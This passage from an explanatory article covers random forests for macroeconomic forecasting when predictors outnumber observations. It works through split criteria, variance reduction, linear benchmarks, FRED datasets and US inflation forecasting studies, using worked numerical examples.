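# Random forests for macroeconomic forecasting when predictors outnumber observations

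## The forecasting problem and how a random forest works

A random forest is a prediction method that averages the predictions of many regression trees. Each tree sorts past observations into groups using yes-or-no questions about their predictors, then predicts the average outcome in the group where a new case lands. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, gave the method its standard form and tested it mainly on classification problems such as medical diagnosis and handwritten zip codes. Economists now use it to forecast inflation, output and unemployment. In these forecasts, predictors can outnumber observations because statistical agencies publish hundreds of series, but each series grows by only one observation a month or a quarter.

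The forecaster's task looks simple on paper. Let $y_t$ be the value at date $t$ of the series of interest, say GDP growth, and let $X_t$ hold everything the forecaster knows at that date. The aim is a function $g$ such that

$$y_{t+h} = g(X_t) + e_{t+h},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $e_{t+h}$ is the part nobody could have foreseen. With quarterly data, $h=1$ means next quarter and $h=8$ means two years ahead. A direct forecast pairs each $X_t$ with the outcome $h$ periods later and fits a separate $g$ for every horizon. The alternative is to fit a one-period model and feed its forecasts back into it, but with hundreds of predictors that would require a forecast of every one of them. Most of the work on forests is therefore direct.

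### The data

Nearly all the US experiments draw on two public files. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) compiles 134 monthly series, starting in January 1959, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Until then, researchers had mostly extended a collection that James Stock and Mark Watson began in 1996 with 76 series. Many got their updates from a subscription service whose licence barred them from sharing the data, which made replication difficult. Updating was also laborious because agencies rename, redefine and discontinue series. In the first FRED-MD file, 19 of the 134 series needed splicing or adjustment.

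The monthly file has no GDP, consumption or investment, which the national accounts report quarterly. McCracken and Ng (2021) included them in *FRED-QD*, a set of 248 quarterly series starting in 1959Q1. Its 14 groups range from the national accounts and employment to exchange rates and corporate balance sheets. By then the monthly file had shrunk to 128 series.

Most of these series trend upward, so forecasters first transform them to make them stationary, meaning roughly that their average and variability do not drift over time. Each series comes with one of seven transformation codes: (1) no change, (2) first difference, (3) second difference, (4) logarithm, (5) first difference of the logarithm, (6) second difference of the logarithm, or (7) change in the growth rate. The benchmark codes in FRED-QD use only 1, 2, 5 and 6, and code 5, which turns a level into a growth rate, is by far the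 most common. Forecasters who use trees have another reason to transform the data. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2021) point out in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* that a split on the raw level of GDP is little more than a split by date.

Choosing the codes involves judgement. The benchmark for price indexes is code 6, so the predictor is the change in inflation rather than inflation itself. McCracken and Ng compared the benchmark codes with codes derived from statistical tests for trends. The test-based codes typically gave better forecasts of prices, while the benchmark codes more often did better for real and financial series.

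### More columns than rows

In *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, Goulet Coulombe (2021) ran a quarterly experiment that included an ordinary random forest with eight lags of every series in FRED-QD. That makes $248 \times 8 = 1{,}984$ candidate predictors, or columns on which the forest may split. The first training sample runs from 1961Q3 to 2002Q4, which is 166 quarters, or about one row for every twelve columns. Monthly data provide more rows, but predictors can still outnumber them. Twelve lags of 134 series would make 1,608 columns, and the whole panel that McCracken and Ng analysed in 2015 had 658 months.

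Ordinary least squares breaks down at this point. It looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the sum of squared errors, and when the answer is unique it is

$$\hat\beta = (X'X)^{-1}X'y.$$

Here $X$ has 166 rows and 1,984 columns, so its rank is at most 166. The 1,984 by 1,984 matrix $X'X$ has the same rank as $X$, so it has no inverse. The coefficients can change in at least 1,818 independent directions without changing any fitted value.

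A small example shows why this is a problem for forecasting. Suppose there is one observation and two predictors, with $x=(1,2)$ and $y=3$. The coefficients $(3,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,\,1.5)$ all fit perfectly, but for a new observation with $x=(2,1)$ they predict 6, 3 and 1.5. Choosing among them requires some criterion other than fit.

### Growing one tree

A regression tree starts with all the training observations in one group, called a node, and splits that node in two at some value of some predictor. It then splits each of the two new nodes, and so on. The nodes left at the end are called leaves, and the tree's prediction in each leaf is the average outcome of the observations there.

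What remains is to say which cut is best. Borup, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting predictors in random forest regression*, write out the usual criterion. For a node $A$, a predictor $i$ and a cut point $\tau$, let $A_L$ contain the observations with predictor $i$ at or below $\tau$ and $A_R$ the rest. The gain from the cut is

$$L_n(i,\tau,A)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{j \in A}(Y_j-\bar Y_{A})^2-\sum_{j \in A_L}(Y_j-\bar Y_{A_L})^2-\sum_{j \in A_R}(Y_j-\bar Y_{A_R})^2\right],$$

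where $n$ is the sample size and each $\bar Y$ is the average outcome in the node named by its subscript. In words, it is the fall in squared error from using two averages where there was one. The algorithm computes this for every available predictor and every cut point, and keeps the largest.

Eight quarters of invented data are enough to do the calculation by hand. The predictor is the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and the outcome is GDP growth in the following quarter. The rows are sorted from the lowest spread to the highest.

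| Term spread | Growth next quarter (%) | Squared error if the cut falls just below this row |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2 | 20.0 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 16.0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17.9 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 28.0 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 31.4 |
| 3.1 | 3 | no cut possible |

Average growth over all eight quarters is 1.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 34. A cut between 0.4 and 1.0 puts −2, 0 and −1 on the left, with an average of −1 and squared errors that add up to 2. It puts 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 on the right, with an average of 3 and squared errors that also add up to 2. The total drops from 34 to 4, so $L_n=(34-4)/8=3.75$, much higher than for any other cut. Software usually places the cut halfway, at 0.7. The tree now predicts a contraction of 1% when the spread is at or below 0.7, and growth of 3% otherwise.

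The algorithm then repeats the search inside each half. The best cut of the right-hand group on the spread is at 1.75, and it lowers the error there only from 2 to about 1.2. That looks like noise, but an algorithm that grows trees to full depth will make this cut or another like it. The algorithm is also greedy, meaning it takes the best cut at each step and never revises an earlier one, because comparing all possible trees would take far too long.

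Two properties of trees matter a good deal in macroeconomics. First, trees can capture interactions that nobody specified beforehand. If the next split on the low-spread side uses credit growth, and the high-spread side has no such split, then credit growth matters only when the spread is low. Second, trees handle smooth relationships poorly. When this quarter's value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus noise, least squares needs a single slope, whereas a tree has to approximate the line with a series of steps. Goulet Coulombe points out that in short samples this uses up splits that could have captured subtler patterns.

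### From one tree to a forest

A deep tree is unstable. Remove a few quarters and the first cut may move to another series, after which everything below it changes too. The forest makes use of the instability by growing many different trees and averaging them. The procedure is short:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample: pick $n$ observations at random from the $n$ in the training data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
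2. Grow a tree on that sample. At every node, draw a fresh random subset of the predictors and look for the best cut among those only.
3. Stop cutting when the nodes reach a minimum size. Do not prune the tree afterwards.
4. Repeat this $B$ times, often several hundred, and average the $B$ predictions.

In step 1, each quarter is left out of a given bootstrap sample with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37% for 166 quarters. Each tree therefore omits about 61 quarters on average, and Breiman used the omitted cases to estimate a forest's error without a separate test set. But neighbouring quarters resemble each other, so an omitted quarter often has near-copies in the sample. Goulet Coulombe therefore resamples two-year blocks in a modified version of the forest.

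The main tuning parameter is the size of the random subset in step 2, called mtry in software. Borup and colleagues record that its defaults differ greatly. The table applies them to the 1,984 candidates above.

| Software | Default mtry with $p$ predictors | Value for $p=1{,}984$ |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (Python) | $p$ | 1,984 |
| randomForest (R), TreeBagger (MATLAB) | $p/3$, rounded up | 662 |
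| ranger (R) | $\sqrt p$, rounded down | 44 |

When mtry equals $p$, there is no random selection of predictors, and the method reduces to bagging, an older technique that relies on the bootstrap alone. If an economist reports "default settings" without naming the package, readers can't tell which value of mtry was used. Breiman's experiments used even smaller values, either a single predictor per split or a number that grows with the logarithm of $p$ and would be 11 here.

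Why draw predictors at random, if that forces the algorithm to pass over good cuts? The answer lies in the variance of an average. Suppose each tree's prediction at some point has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two trees have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a sum of $B$ predictions contains $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ covariances, each of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $B^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}T_b\right)=\frac{1}{B^2}\left[B\sigma^2+B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2 .$$

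Adding trees shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. With $\sigma^2=4$ and $\rho=0.5$, the variance is 2.2 with ten trees and 2.004 with 500, and adding more cannot bring it below 2. If a smaller mtry lowers the correlation to 0.2, the variance with 500 trees is 0.81. Averaging doesn't change bias, because the average of $B$ trees has the same expected value as any one of them. Any improvement over a single tree must therefore come from lower variance, which is the reason Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) give for making the trees less alike in the chapter *Random Forests* of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. In their simulation with 50 equally useful predictors, the correlation between trees fell steadily as mtry fell, while the variance of a single tree hardly changed over most of the range.

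In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between two trees' predictions across repeated draws of the training data, not the similarity of the trees within one finished forest. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, derives the same identity with the predictors held fixed and attributes the part that averaging more trees cannot remove to two causes: trees reuse the same outcomes, and even trees grown on separate observations tend to form similar groupings. O'Connell proves that this part is strictly above zero under minimal conditions. It is probably large in macroeconomic samples, because whichever quarters a tree draws, its information about recessions comes from the same handful of episodes.

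Mtry can also be too small. When few predictors are useful, a small draw will often contain no useful ones, and the tree must then split on an irrelevant predictor. The best value depends on the problem, and Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advise tuning it.

One more consequence follows from the leaf averages. Each tree's prediction is a mean of past outcomes, so the forest's prediction is a weighted mean of past outcomes,

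$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,Y_i ,\qquad w_i(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)=1 ,$$

with large weights on quarters that often share a leaf with the present one. A forest forecast is in effect an average over the most similar quarters on record, where the trees define what counts as similar. It can never fall below the worst outcome in the training sample or rise above the best. A linear model has no such limit, for good or ill.

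### What trees solve and what they leave unsolved

The trees in a random forest search one column at a time and never invert a matrix, so 1,984 columns only take longer to search than 20, and two nearly identical columns don't disrupt the calculation. Goulet Coulombe separates this computational side of the dimensionality problem, which forests largely avoid, from the statistical side, which remains. The statistical side depends on the ratio of predictors to observations, because with enough candidates, some useless ones will fit a small sample well by chance.

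In the eight-quarter example above, many useless predictors can match a useful one by chance. Suppose the term spread is the only useful series and the other 1,983 columns are pure noise. A noise column splits the quarters as well as the spread does if the three weak quarters rank lowest or highest in it. Three quarters can occupy eight ranks in 56 ways, and two of those put them all at one end, so each noise column has a 1 in 28 chance of matching the spread. On average, about 71 noise columns would do so, and the algorithm could not distinguish them from the real predictor.

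With all 166 quarters in the node, a coincidence that complete is practically impossible, and a strong predictor will stand out. A weaker one may not, because about 99 of the 1,983 noise columns would also pass a significance test at the 5% level. Each cut makes the nodes smaller, until a deep tree is choosing among thousands of columns using only a few quarters of data.

Averaging gives the forest some protection against noise predictors, because different trees split on different ones and their errors partly cancel. This is one reason why trees that overfit badly can still form a forest that predicts well. But a split on noise still leaves less data for the splits below it. Borup and colleagues call a predictor strong if it enters the true regression function and weak if it does not, and they suggest that typical forecasting problems have 100 or more predictors, of which perhaps five are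 strong.

Lags add another difficulty. If the average of a series over the past two years matters, a tree can capture it only by splitting on individual lags, perhaps the first, then the seventh, then the third, and each split leaves fewer observations for the next. Goulet Coulombe addresses this with moving average factors, which compress the lags of each series into a few columns before the trees are grown.

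### The linear alternatives

Before economists used random forests, they already had methods for data with more predictors than observations. These methods serve as alternatives to forests, as benchmarks, and sometimes as components of forest-based methods.

Ridge regression and LASSO keep the linear model and add a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\min_\beta \sum_t (y_{t+h}-X_t\beta)^2+\lambda\sum_k \beta_k^2 \quad\text{(ridge)},\qquad \min_\beta \sum_t (y_{t+h}-X_t\beta)^2+\lambda\sum_k |\beta_k| \quad\text{(LASSO)}.$$

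$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the forecaster usually picks it by testing several values on data held back from the fit. Ridge has the solution $(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible however many columns $X$ has. In the miniature case with $x=(1,2)$, $y=3$ and $\lambda=1$, each method now has a single solution, which is $(0.5,\,1)$ for ridge and $(0,\,1.375)$ for LASSO. Ridge spreads the weight over both predictors, while the absolute values in the LASSO penalty push the less useful coefficient to zero, so LASSO selects variables as well as shrinking their coefficients.

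Common factors instead reduce many series to a few. A common factor is a principal component computed across many series at the same date. It is a weighted sum of the standardised series, with weights chosen to account for as much of their total variation as possible. The second factor accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. In the full FRED-QD panel, McCracken and Ng find seven factors that together explain 49.7% of the variation in 248 series. The first accounts for 20% and follows employment and industrial production. The second, at 8%, moves with interest-rate spreads and housing permits, and the third, at 7%, with consumer prices. Replacing the 248 series with these seven factors therefore discards about half the variation. Because the calculation doesn't use the target variable, the discarded part may include a series that matters for inflation but for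 little else.

The standard benchmark is much humbler. An autoregression (AR) forecasts a series from its own recent past,

$$y_{t+h}=c+\sum_{i=1}^{p_y}\phi_i\,y_{t+1-i}+e_{t+h},$$

where $p_y$ is the number of past values. The factor model (FM) adds the current and past values of a few common factors to the right-hand side. In Goulet Coulombe's quarterly experiment the AR has four lags, and the FM has those four plus two lags of each of the first two factors. Counting the constant, that is nine coefficients for 166 quarters. Such small models are hard to beat, particularly for series that change slowly, and a forest with 1,984 columns has to earn its keep against them.

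### Keeping score

A deep tree can fit almost any past data, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will forecast well. Forecasters therefore run a pseudo-out-of-sample test, which forecasts past periods using only data from earlier ones. Goulet Coulombe first trains the models on data up to the end of 2002, then forecasts the 48 quarters from 2003Q1 to 2014Q4, extending the training sample over time and re-estimating most models every two years. The same restriction on data must apply to every step, including the construction of predictors. If the forecaster computes common factors once on the full sample, the forecasts for 2003 contain information from 2014. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore rebuild all constructed predictors at each date.

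The replay is called "pseudo" because it usually uses better data than forecasters had at the time. Agencies revise their figures for years, and most experiments use today's revised numbers for every past date. Forecasters also had to work with missing values. The FRED-QD file of July 2019 lacked 41 of the values for the quarter that had just ended, the August file lacked 18, and only the September file was complete. A real-time test uses the files as they stood on each date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers past versions of the monthly data back to August 1999 but past versions of the quarterly data only back to May 2018, so a test on the quarterly file's own past versions can cover only recent years.

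The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For $P$ forecasts $\hat y_t$ of outcomes $y_t$,

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{t}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}.$$

Relative RMSE is a model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, so 0.90 means an RMSE 10% lower than that of the AR benchmark, and a value above 1 means a worse forecast. Because the errors are squared, large ones have a disproportionate effect. Suppose the benchmark misses by 1 point in 47 quarters and by 8 points in one crisis quarter, which gives an RMSE of 1.52. Another model makes the same errors except in the crisis quarter, where it misses by 4 points. Its RMSE is 1.15 and its relative RMSE is 0.75, a 25% improvement that comes entirely from one quarter.

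The Diebold-Mariano test, named after the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, asks whether such a gap could easily be chance. For each date it takes the difference between the two squared errors, $d_t=e_{\text{benchmark},t}^2-e_{\text{model},t}^2$, and compares the average difference with its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega/P}} .$$

Here $\hat\omega$ estimates the variance of $d_t$ and allows for correlation over time, because two-year forecasts made in neighbouring quarters miss many of the same shocks. If the two models are equally accurate, $DM$ is approximately standard normal in large samples, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. In the invented example, $d_t$ is zero in 47 quarters and $64-16=48$ in the last, so its average is 1. Ignoring correlation over time, the standard error is 0.99 and the statistic is 1.01, so the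 25% improvement in RMSE is not statistically significant.

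## Forecasting US inflation with a large monthly dataset

Economists have long struggled to forecast inflation better than very simple models do. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019) challenged that record using a random forest and most of the series in FRED-MD. They circulated a first draft in 2018, and the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published the paper in 2021. On data up to 2015, their forest had lower errors than nearly every other model they tried. Later tests have confirmed this result on the same sample but found that it holds much less widely on other data.

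### The experiment

Medeiros and colleagues forecast monthly inflation in the consumer price index (CPI), measured as the change in the logarithm of the index. They therefore difference prices once, whereas the benchmark codes would difference them twice. Their data come from the January 2016 file, which has 122 series with no gaps from January 1960 to December 2015. They add four common factors to make 126 series. Four lags of each series give 504 columns, and four lags of inflation bring the total to 508 candidate predictors.

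The pseudo-out-of-sample test covers the 312 months from January 1990 to December 2015. Each forecast uses a rolling window that drops the oldest month as it adds a new one, so old economic conditions eventually leave the training data. After some months are lost to lags and forecast horizons, the windows hold 343 to 354 months for the forecasts of 1990–2000 and 475 to 486 months for those of 2001–2015, always fewer than the number of predictors.

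Each horizon from one to twelve months has its own model. The monthly forecasts are also added up to predict total inflation over the next three, six and twelve months, which is the path-average approach without the final division. This makes 15 horizons. The forest has 500 trees, and each split is chosen from a third of the predictors. Splitting stops at about five months per leaf, and the data are resampled in blocks of months.

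Three of the rival models use only past inflation. The random walk predicts that inflation will stay at its latest value. The AR model uses a number of lags selected by a statistical criterion. The unobserved components model with stochastic volatility (UCSV) treats inflation as a slow-moving trend plus noise whose size changes over time, and uses the current trend as its forecast. The other rivals use the large dataset but are linear: LASSO, ridge and several related methods, three kinds of factor model, and three methods that average many regressions. The comparison also includes averages of different models' forecasts.

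### How large the gains were

The table gives RMSE ratios. The last three columns come from dividing the published ratios by each other. Those ratios are rounded, so the results may be off by about 0.01.

| Forecast | AR ÷ random walk | Forest ÷ random walk | Forest ÷ AR | Forest ÷ AR, 1990–2000 | Forest ÷ AR, 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month ahead | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
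| 3 months ahead | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 6 months ahead | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 9 months ahead | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 12 months ahead | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Total, next 3 months | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Total, next 6 months | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Total, next 12 months | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The forest's RMSE, averaged over all 15 horizons, was 27% below the random walk's. Medeiros and colleagues describe the gain as up to 30% in mean squared error, but their tables report RMSE, so the reduction in mean squared error is closer to half. The forest's advantage over the AR for single months was much smaller, at 7% to 10%.

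The random walk is an easy benchmark for single months. Monthly inflation is noisy, and a forecast that repeats the latest month repeats its noise as well. Take a stationary series whose correlation with its own value $h$ months earlier is $\rho_h$. A forecaster who predicted its true mean every time would achieve

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{mean}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{random walk}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho_h)}},$$

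which is 0.71 when the correlation is zero. In the test period the correlation was 0.42 at one month and averaged only about 0.01 over lags of two to 36 months. From two months ahead onwards, then, the forest did roughly as well as a constant would have done, provided the forecaster had known the right constant. Nobody knew it in 1990, when the training data still included the high inflation of the 1970s, so this is an achievement, but a more modest one than "30%" suggests. One month ahead, the constant would have scored 0.92 and the forest scored 0.84, so there the predictors did carry information about the coming month.

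The forest's lead over the AR is far larger for yearly totals than for single months, probably because small persistent errors, such as getting the general level of inflation slightly wrong, add up. Suppose a model's monthly errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points. Adding a constant error of 0.07 points raises the monthly RMSE by only 3%. Over twelve months, the constant part grows twelvefold and the random part only by $\sqrt{12}$, so the RMSE of the yearly total rises by 34%.

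The forest's gains also varied by period and were larger when inflation was more volatile. Monthly inflation had a standard deviation of 0.17 points in 1990–2000 and 0.32 points in 2001–2015. For the six-month total in the 1990s, the forest's RMSE was only 2% below the random walk's, and its mean absolute error was 15% above. In 2001–2015, both measures were more than 30% below the random walk's. Over the full period, Diebold-Mariano-type tests comparing the forest with the AR gave p-values of 0.08 or less at every horizon.

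Much of the improvement came from the large dataset rather than the trees. Averaged over all horizons, RMSE relative to the random walk was 0.84 for the AR, 0.76 for ridge and 0.73 for the forest, so ridge, a linear model, achieved most of the forest's gain over the AR. Ridge's main weakness was the twelve-month total, where its ratio was 0.89 against the forest's 0.77. A further test compared squared errors in months of high and low economic uncertainty, for forecasts one, three and twelve months ahead and for the twelve-month total. The forest's advantage over ridge was statistically significant only for the twelve-month total in high-uncertainty months.

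Factor models did poorly, with an average of 0.84 and a score of 1.17 for the yearly total. The paper attributes this to a few factors compressing the data too much. It rules out a missing factor structure as the cause, since a small number of factors clearly dominated the predictors throughout.

Even in the original study, the forest was not always the most accurate method. A robustness check used boosted trees, which grow in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They scored 0.71 for the twelve-month total, clearly better than the forest. A LASSO-type regression with squares and products of the predictors matched or beat the forest at seven of the twelve single-month horizons, which suggests that interactions between predictors mattered. For core CPI, bagged linear regressions did best at short horizons, while the random walk and UCSV were among the best for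 totals.

### Variable selection or nonlinearity?

A forest uses different variables from a linear model and turns them into a forecast differently. Medeiros and colleagues built two hybrid models to separate the effects of these differences.

The linear hybrid grows a small tree of 20 nodes on each bootstrap sample. It then enters the variables on which that tree split, at most 20, in an ordinary least squares regression, and averages the forecasts from these regressions. If the hybrid were as accurate as the forest, variable selection would be enough to explain the forest's success.

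The other hybrid selects variables with the adaptive LASSO, a two-step version of LASSO that penalises a variable more heavily if its first-step coefficient was small. The hybrid then grows a full forest on the selected variables alone. This is an early case of targeting, for which Borup and colleagues later developed a theory. If the hybrid matched the ordinary forest, the forest's own selection of variables would matter little.

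Together with the two parent methods, the hybrids fill a two-by-two comparison. The numbers are again RMSE relative to the random walk, for 1990–2015.

| Variables from | Forecast from | Average, 15 horizons | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | Total, next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive LASSO | Linear model | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive LASSO | Forest | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
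| Trees | Linear model | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Trees | Forest | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The authors conclude that both selection and nonlinearity matter. The averages support them, but the two effects are not equal. Replacing the linear model with a forest lowers the average by 0.03 or 0.04, while replacing the adaptive LASSO's variables with the trees' variables lowers it by 0.01 or 0.02. For the yearly total the gap is wider still, at about 0.16 against 0.03. One month ahead, the best of the four is the linear regression on variables from trees, so nonlinearity brought no benefit there. (The text of the paper has both hybrids beating the forest at that horizon, but in its table only the linear one does.)

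The case for the forest's own variable selection is weaker in real time. A repeat of the test for 2001–2015 used past versions of FRED-MD. The forest kept its lead for totals, with a ratio of 0.65 for the next twelve months against 1.21 for the AR. But for single months, the forest on the adaptive LASSO's variables beat the ordinary forest at eight horizons, tied at three and lost at one. The adaptive LASSO's own forecasts were poor in this test, with a ratio of 1.56 at five months, but its choice of variables was apparently still useful once a forest replaced its coefficients.

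The evidence from the hybrids is limited. A 20-node tree has far fewer splits than the deep trees in the forest, so the linear hybrid uses only part of the forest's variable selection. It also estimates up to 20 coefficients without a penalty, so some of its disadvantage may be estimation error. Selection and nonlinearity also can't really be separated, because a variable that a tree selected because it matters only when unemployment is high may be of little use in a linear equation.

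Besides allowing for nonlinearity, a random forest keeps its forecasts within the range of past outcomes, which limits the damage from unusual predictor values. Medeiros and colleagues suggest economic reasons for nonlinearity, such as a link between employment and inflation that depends on how much slack the economy has, or interest rates that cannot fall much below zero. These reasons may be right, but the forest's advantage is concentrated in the yearly totals, and it could also arise if the trees gave more weight to past months with low inflation and so got the level right. The hybrids can't distinguish between these explanations.

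### Which predictors mattered

A predictor's importance in the forest was measured as the fall in a tree's accuracy, averaged over all trees, when the predictor's values were shuffled among the months that the tree had not used in training. When these scores were added up by group, the leading groups at all horizons were prices, interest and exchange rates, employment, and housing.

For ridge and the adaptive LASSO, the size of a variable's coefficient measured its importance. Ridge relied mainly on past inflation, other prices and employment. The adaptive LASSO used far fewer variables than the forest, and the variables it selected changed with the horizon. In the 1990s, it most often selected the CPI without medical care, producer prices of finished goods and the price index for consumer services for one-month forecasts, and unfilled orders for durable goods and housing starts in the Midwest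 for twelve-month forecasts. After 2000, oil prices became one of its main predictors one month ahead. Only past inflation remained important across horizons.

The forest relied less on past CPI inflation than the linear methods did and more on the prices of particular categories of goods and services. Medeiros and colleagues compare this to a Phillips curve, the textbook relation between inflation, past inflation and unemployment, with detailed prices in place of past inflation. Drawing strong economic conclusions from this pattern would be risky because the CPI without medical care is almost the same series as the CPI. When two predictors are nearly identical, shuffling one does little harm to forecast accuracy because trees can also split on the other.

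The same problem affects the common factors, which had almost no importance in any of the three methods. Factors are combinations of series already in the forest's data, so a low score means that they added little to the other predictors, though they may still be informative. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues later found that common factors alone can be enough to forecast inflation.

### Later tests of the claim

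Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, replicated the original study and confirmed its main findings, including the random forest's lead. They then added many more machine learning methods, applied the old and new methods to Canada and the United Kingdom as well, and extended the sample from January 2016 to October 2022. In these wider tests, other methods were competitive with the forest and often more accurate.

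Naghi and colleagues found the random forest's forecasts disappointing during the pandemic and the high inflation of 2020–2022, when a stochastic volatility model and some gradient boosting methods were more accurate. Boosting had already beaten the forest at forecasting yearly totals in the original study's robustness check. The stochastic volatility model's success is more surprising, because UCSV, a model of the same type, had lost to the forest at every horizon in 1990–2015. The original ranking therefore seems specific to a period in which US inflation was mostly low, though volatile from month to month.

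Evidence from other economies is mixed too. For Brazil, Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos reported in 2017 that an average of many small linear regressions did best. For the euro area, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, in *Density Forecasts of Inflation*, used a quantile regression forest, which predicts a range of outcomes with their probabilities instead of a single average. Its forecasts were competitive with those from good linear models and surveys of forecasters, and its median forecasts were very close to the European Central Bank's. *Inflation in Croatia* compares ten models using four sets of predictors. No model was best throughout, though tree-based methods did better under some conditions.

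The most recent re-examination asks whether the forest itself can be improved. Beck and Wolf (2026), in *Forecasting inflation with the hedged random forest*, kept most of the original design but extended the data to March 2025, which left 464 predictors. They forecast year-over-year inflation for four US price indexes and two Swiss ones. Their change concerns the last step of the method, in which an ordinary forest gives every tree the same weight. The hedged forest chooses the weights $w$ to solve

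$$\min_w\;(w'\mu)^2+w'\Sigma w\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j w_j=1,\quad\sum_j|w_j|\le 2,$$

where $\mu$ holds the average error of each tree and $\Sigma$ the covariances between the trees' errors. The first term is the squared bias of the combined forecast and the second is its variance.

The weights can be negative, so the forecast can fall outside the range of the individual trees' predictions. For example, if two trees predict 2% and 3%, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give 3.5%. An ordinary forest cannot do this, which is a disadvantage when inflation rises faster than the trees predict.

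Averaged over the twelve horizons, the new weights lowered RMSE by 3% for US CPI inflation, 6% for US core CPI and 8% for Swiss core inflation. The gains depended on giving recent errors more influence when estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. When Beck and Wolf counted all past errors equally, the gain for US CPI shrank to about 1%, and for US core CPI the hedged forest did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The improvement was also fastest after recessions. Both results suggest that an ordinary forest is slow to adapt when conditions change. Beck and Wolf compared their method only with the ordinary forest, so their extra decade of data doesn't show whether either version still beats an AR or a random walk.

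## Separating nonlinearity from regularisation in US forecasts

Replacing an autoregression with a random forest usually changes the number of predictors, the shape of the fitted function, the safeguard against overfitting and the tuning method all at once, so any of these could explain an improvement in the forecasts. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020; published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2022), Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these effects and concluded that nonlinearity matters most. However, their forests used common factors rather than thousands of raw predictors.

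### Changing one ingredient at a time

The experiment starts from the AR and the factor model, with common factors computed from the 134 series in FRED-MD. The authors then vary four ingredients:

- the function, which is linear, a random forest or a kernel ridge regression;
- the regularisation, meaning how the model limits overfitting when it has many predictors: a few common factors, or a ridge, LASSO or elastic net penalty (elastic net mixes the other two);
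- the tuning method, which picks settings such as the number of lags and factors;
- the loss function, which sets how heavily the fit penalises errors of different sizes.

There are 46 models in total, 14 that use only the target's own lags and 32 that use the large dataset. Each forecasts industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer prices, housing starts and the term spread at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. The test period covers the 456 months from January 1980 to December 2017, and the training sample grows over time. For every target except the spread, the models directly forecast the average change over the horizon.

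Kernel ridge regression serves as a check on whether the forest's results are peculiar to trees. Its forecast is a weighted sum over past months,

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\sum_i \hat a_i\,K(Z_i,Z_t),\qquad K(Z_i,Z_t)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Z_i-Z_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $Z_t$ holds the predictors at date $t$. The similarity $K$ is 1 when a past month had exactly today's predictor values, and it approaches 0 as the values move apart. A forest instead measures similarity by shared leaves, and its weights on past outcomes cannot be negative.

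### The regression of accuracy on model features

Let $e_{t,h,v,m}$ be the error of model $m$ for target $v$ at horizon $h$ and date $t$. The authors first put errors on a common scale:

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m}=1-\frac{e^2_{t,h,v,m}}{s^2_{v,h}},$$

where $s^2_{v,h}$ is the variance of the target over the test period. Averaged over all dates, $R^2$ is the share of the target's variation that the forecasts explain. To measure the effect of a feature $f$, such as nonlinearity, they take models that differ in that feature and estimate

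$$R^2_{t,h,v,m}=\alpha_f D_{f,m}+\phi_{t,v,h}+u_{t,h,v,m},$$

where $D_{f,m}$ is 1 if the model has the feature and 0 if not. The term $\phi_{t,v,h}$ is a separate intercept for each combination of date, target and horizon, so a month that every model missed badly does not distort the comparison. The coefficient $\alpha_f$ is the average gain in $R^2$ from the feature. With just two models, one target and one horizon, testing whether $\alpha_f$ is zero amounts to a Diebold-Mariano test.

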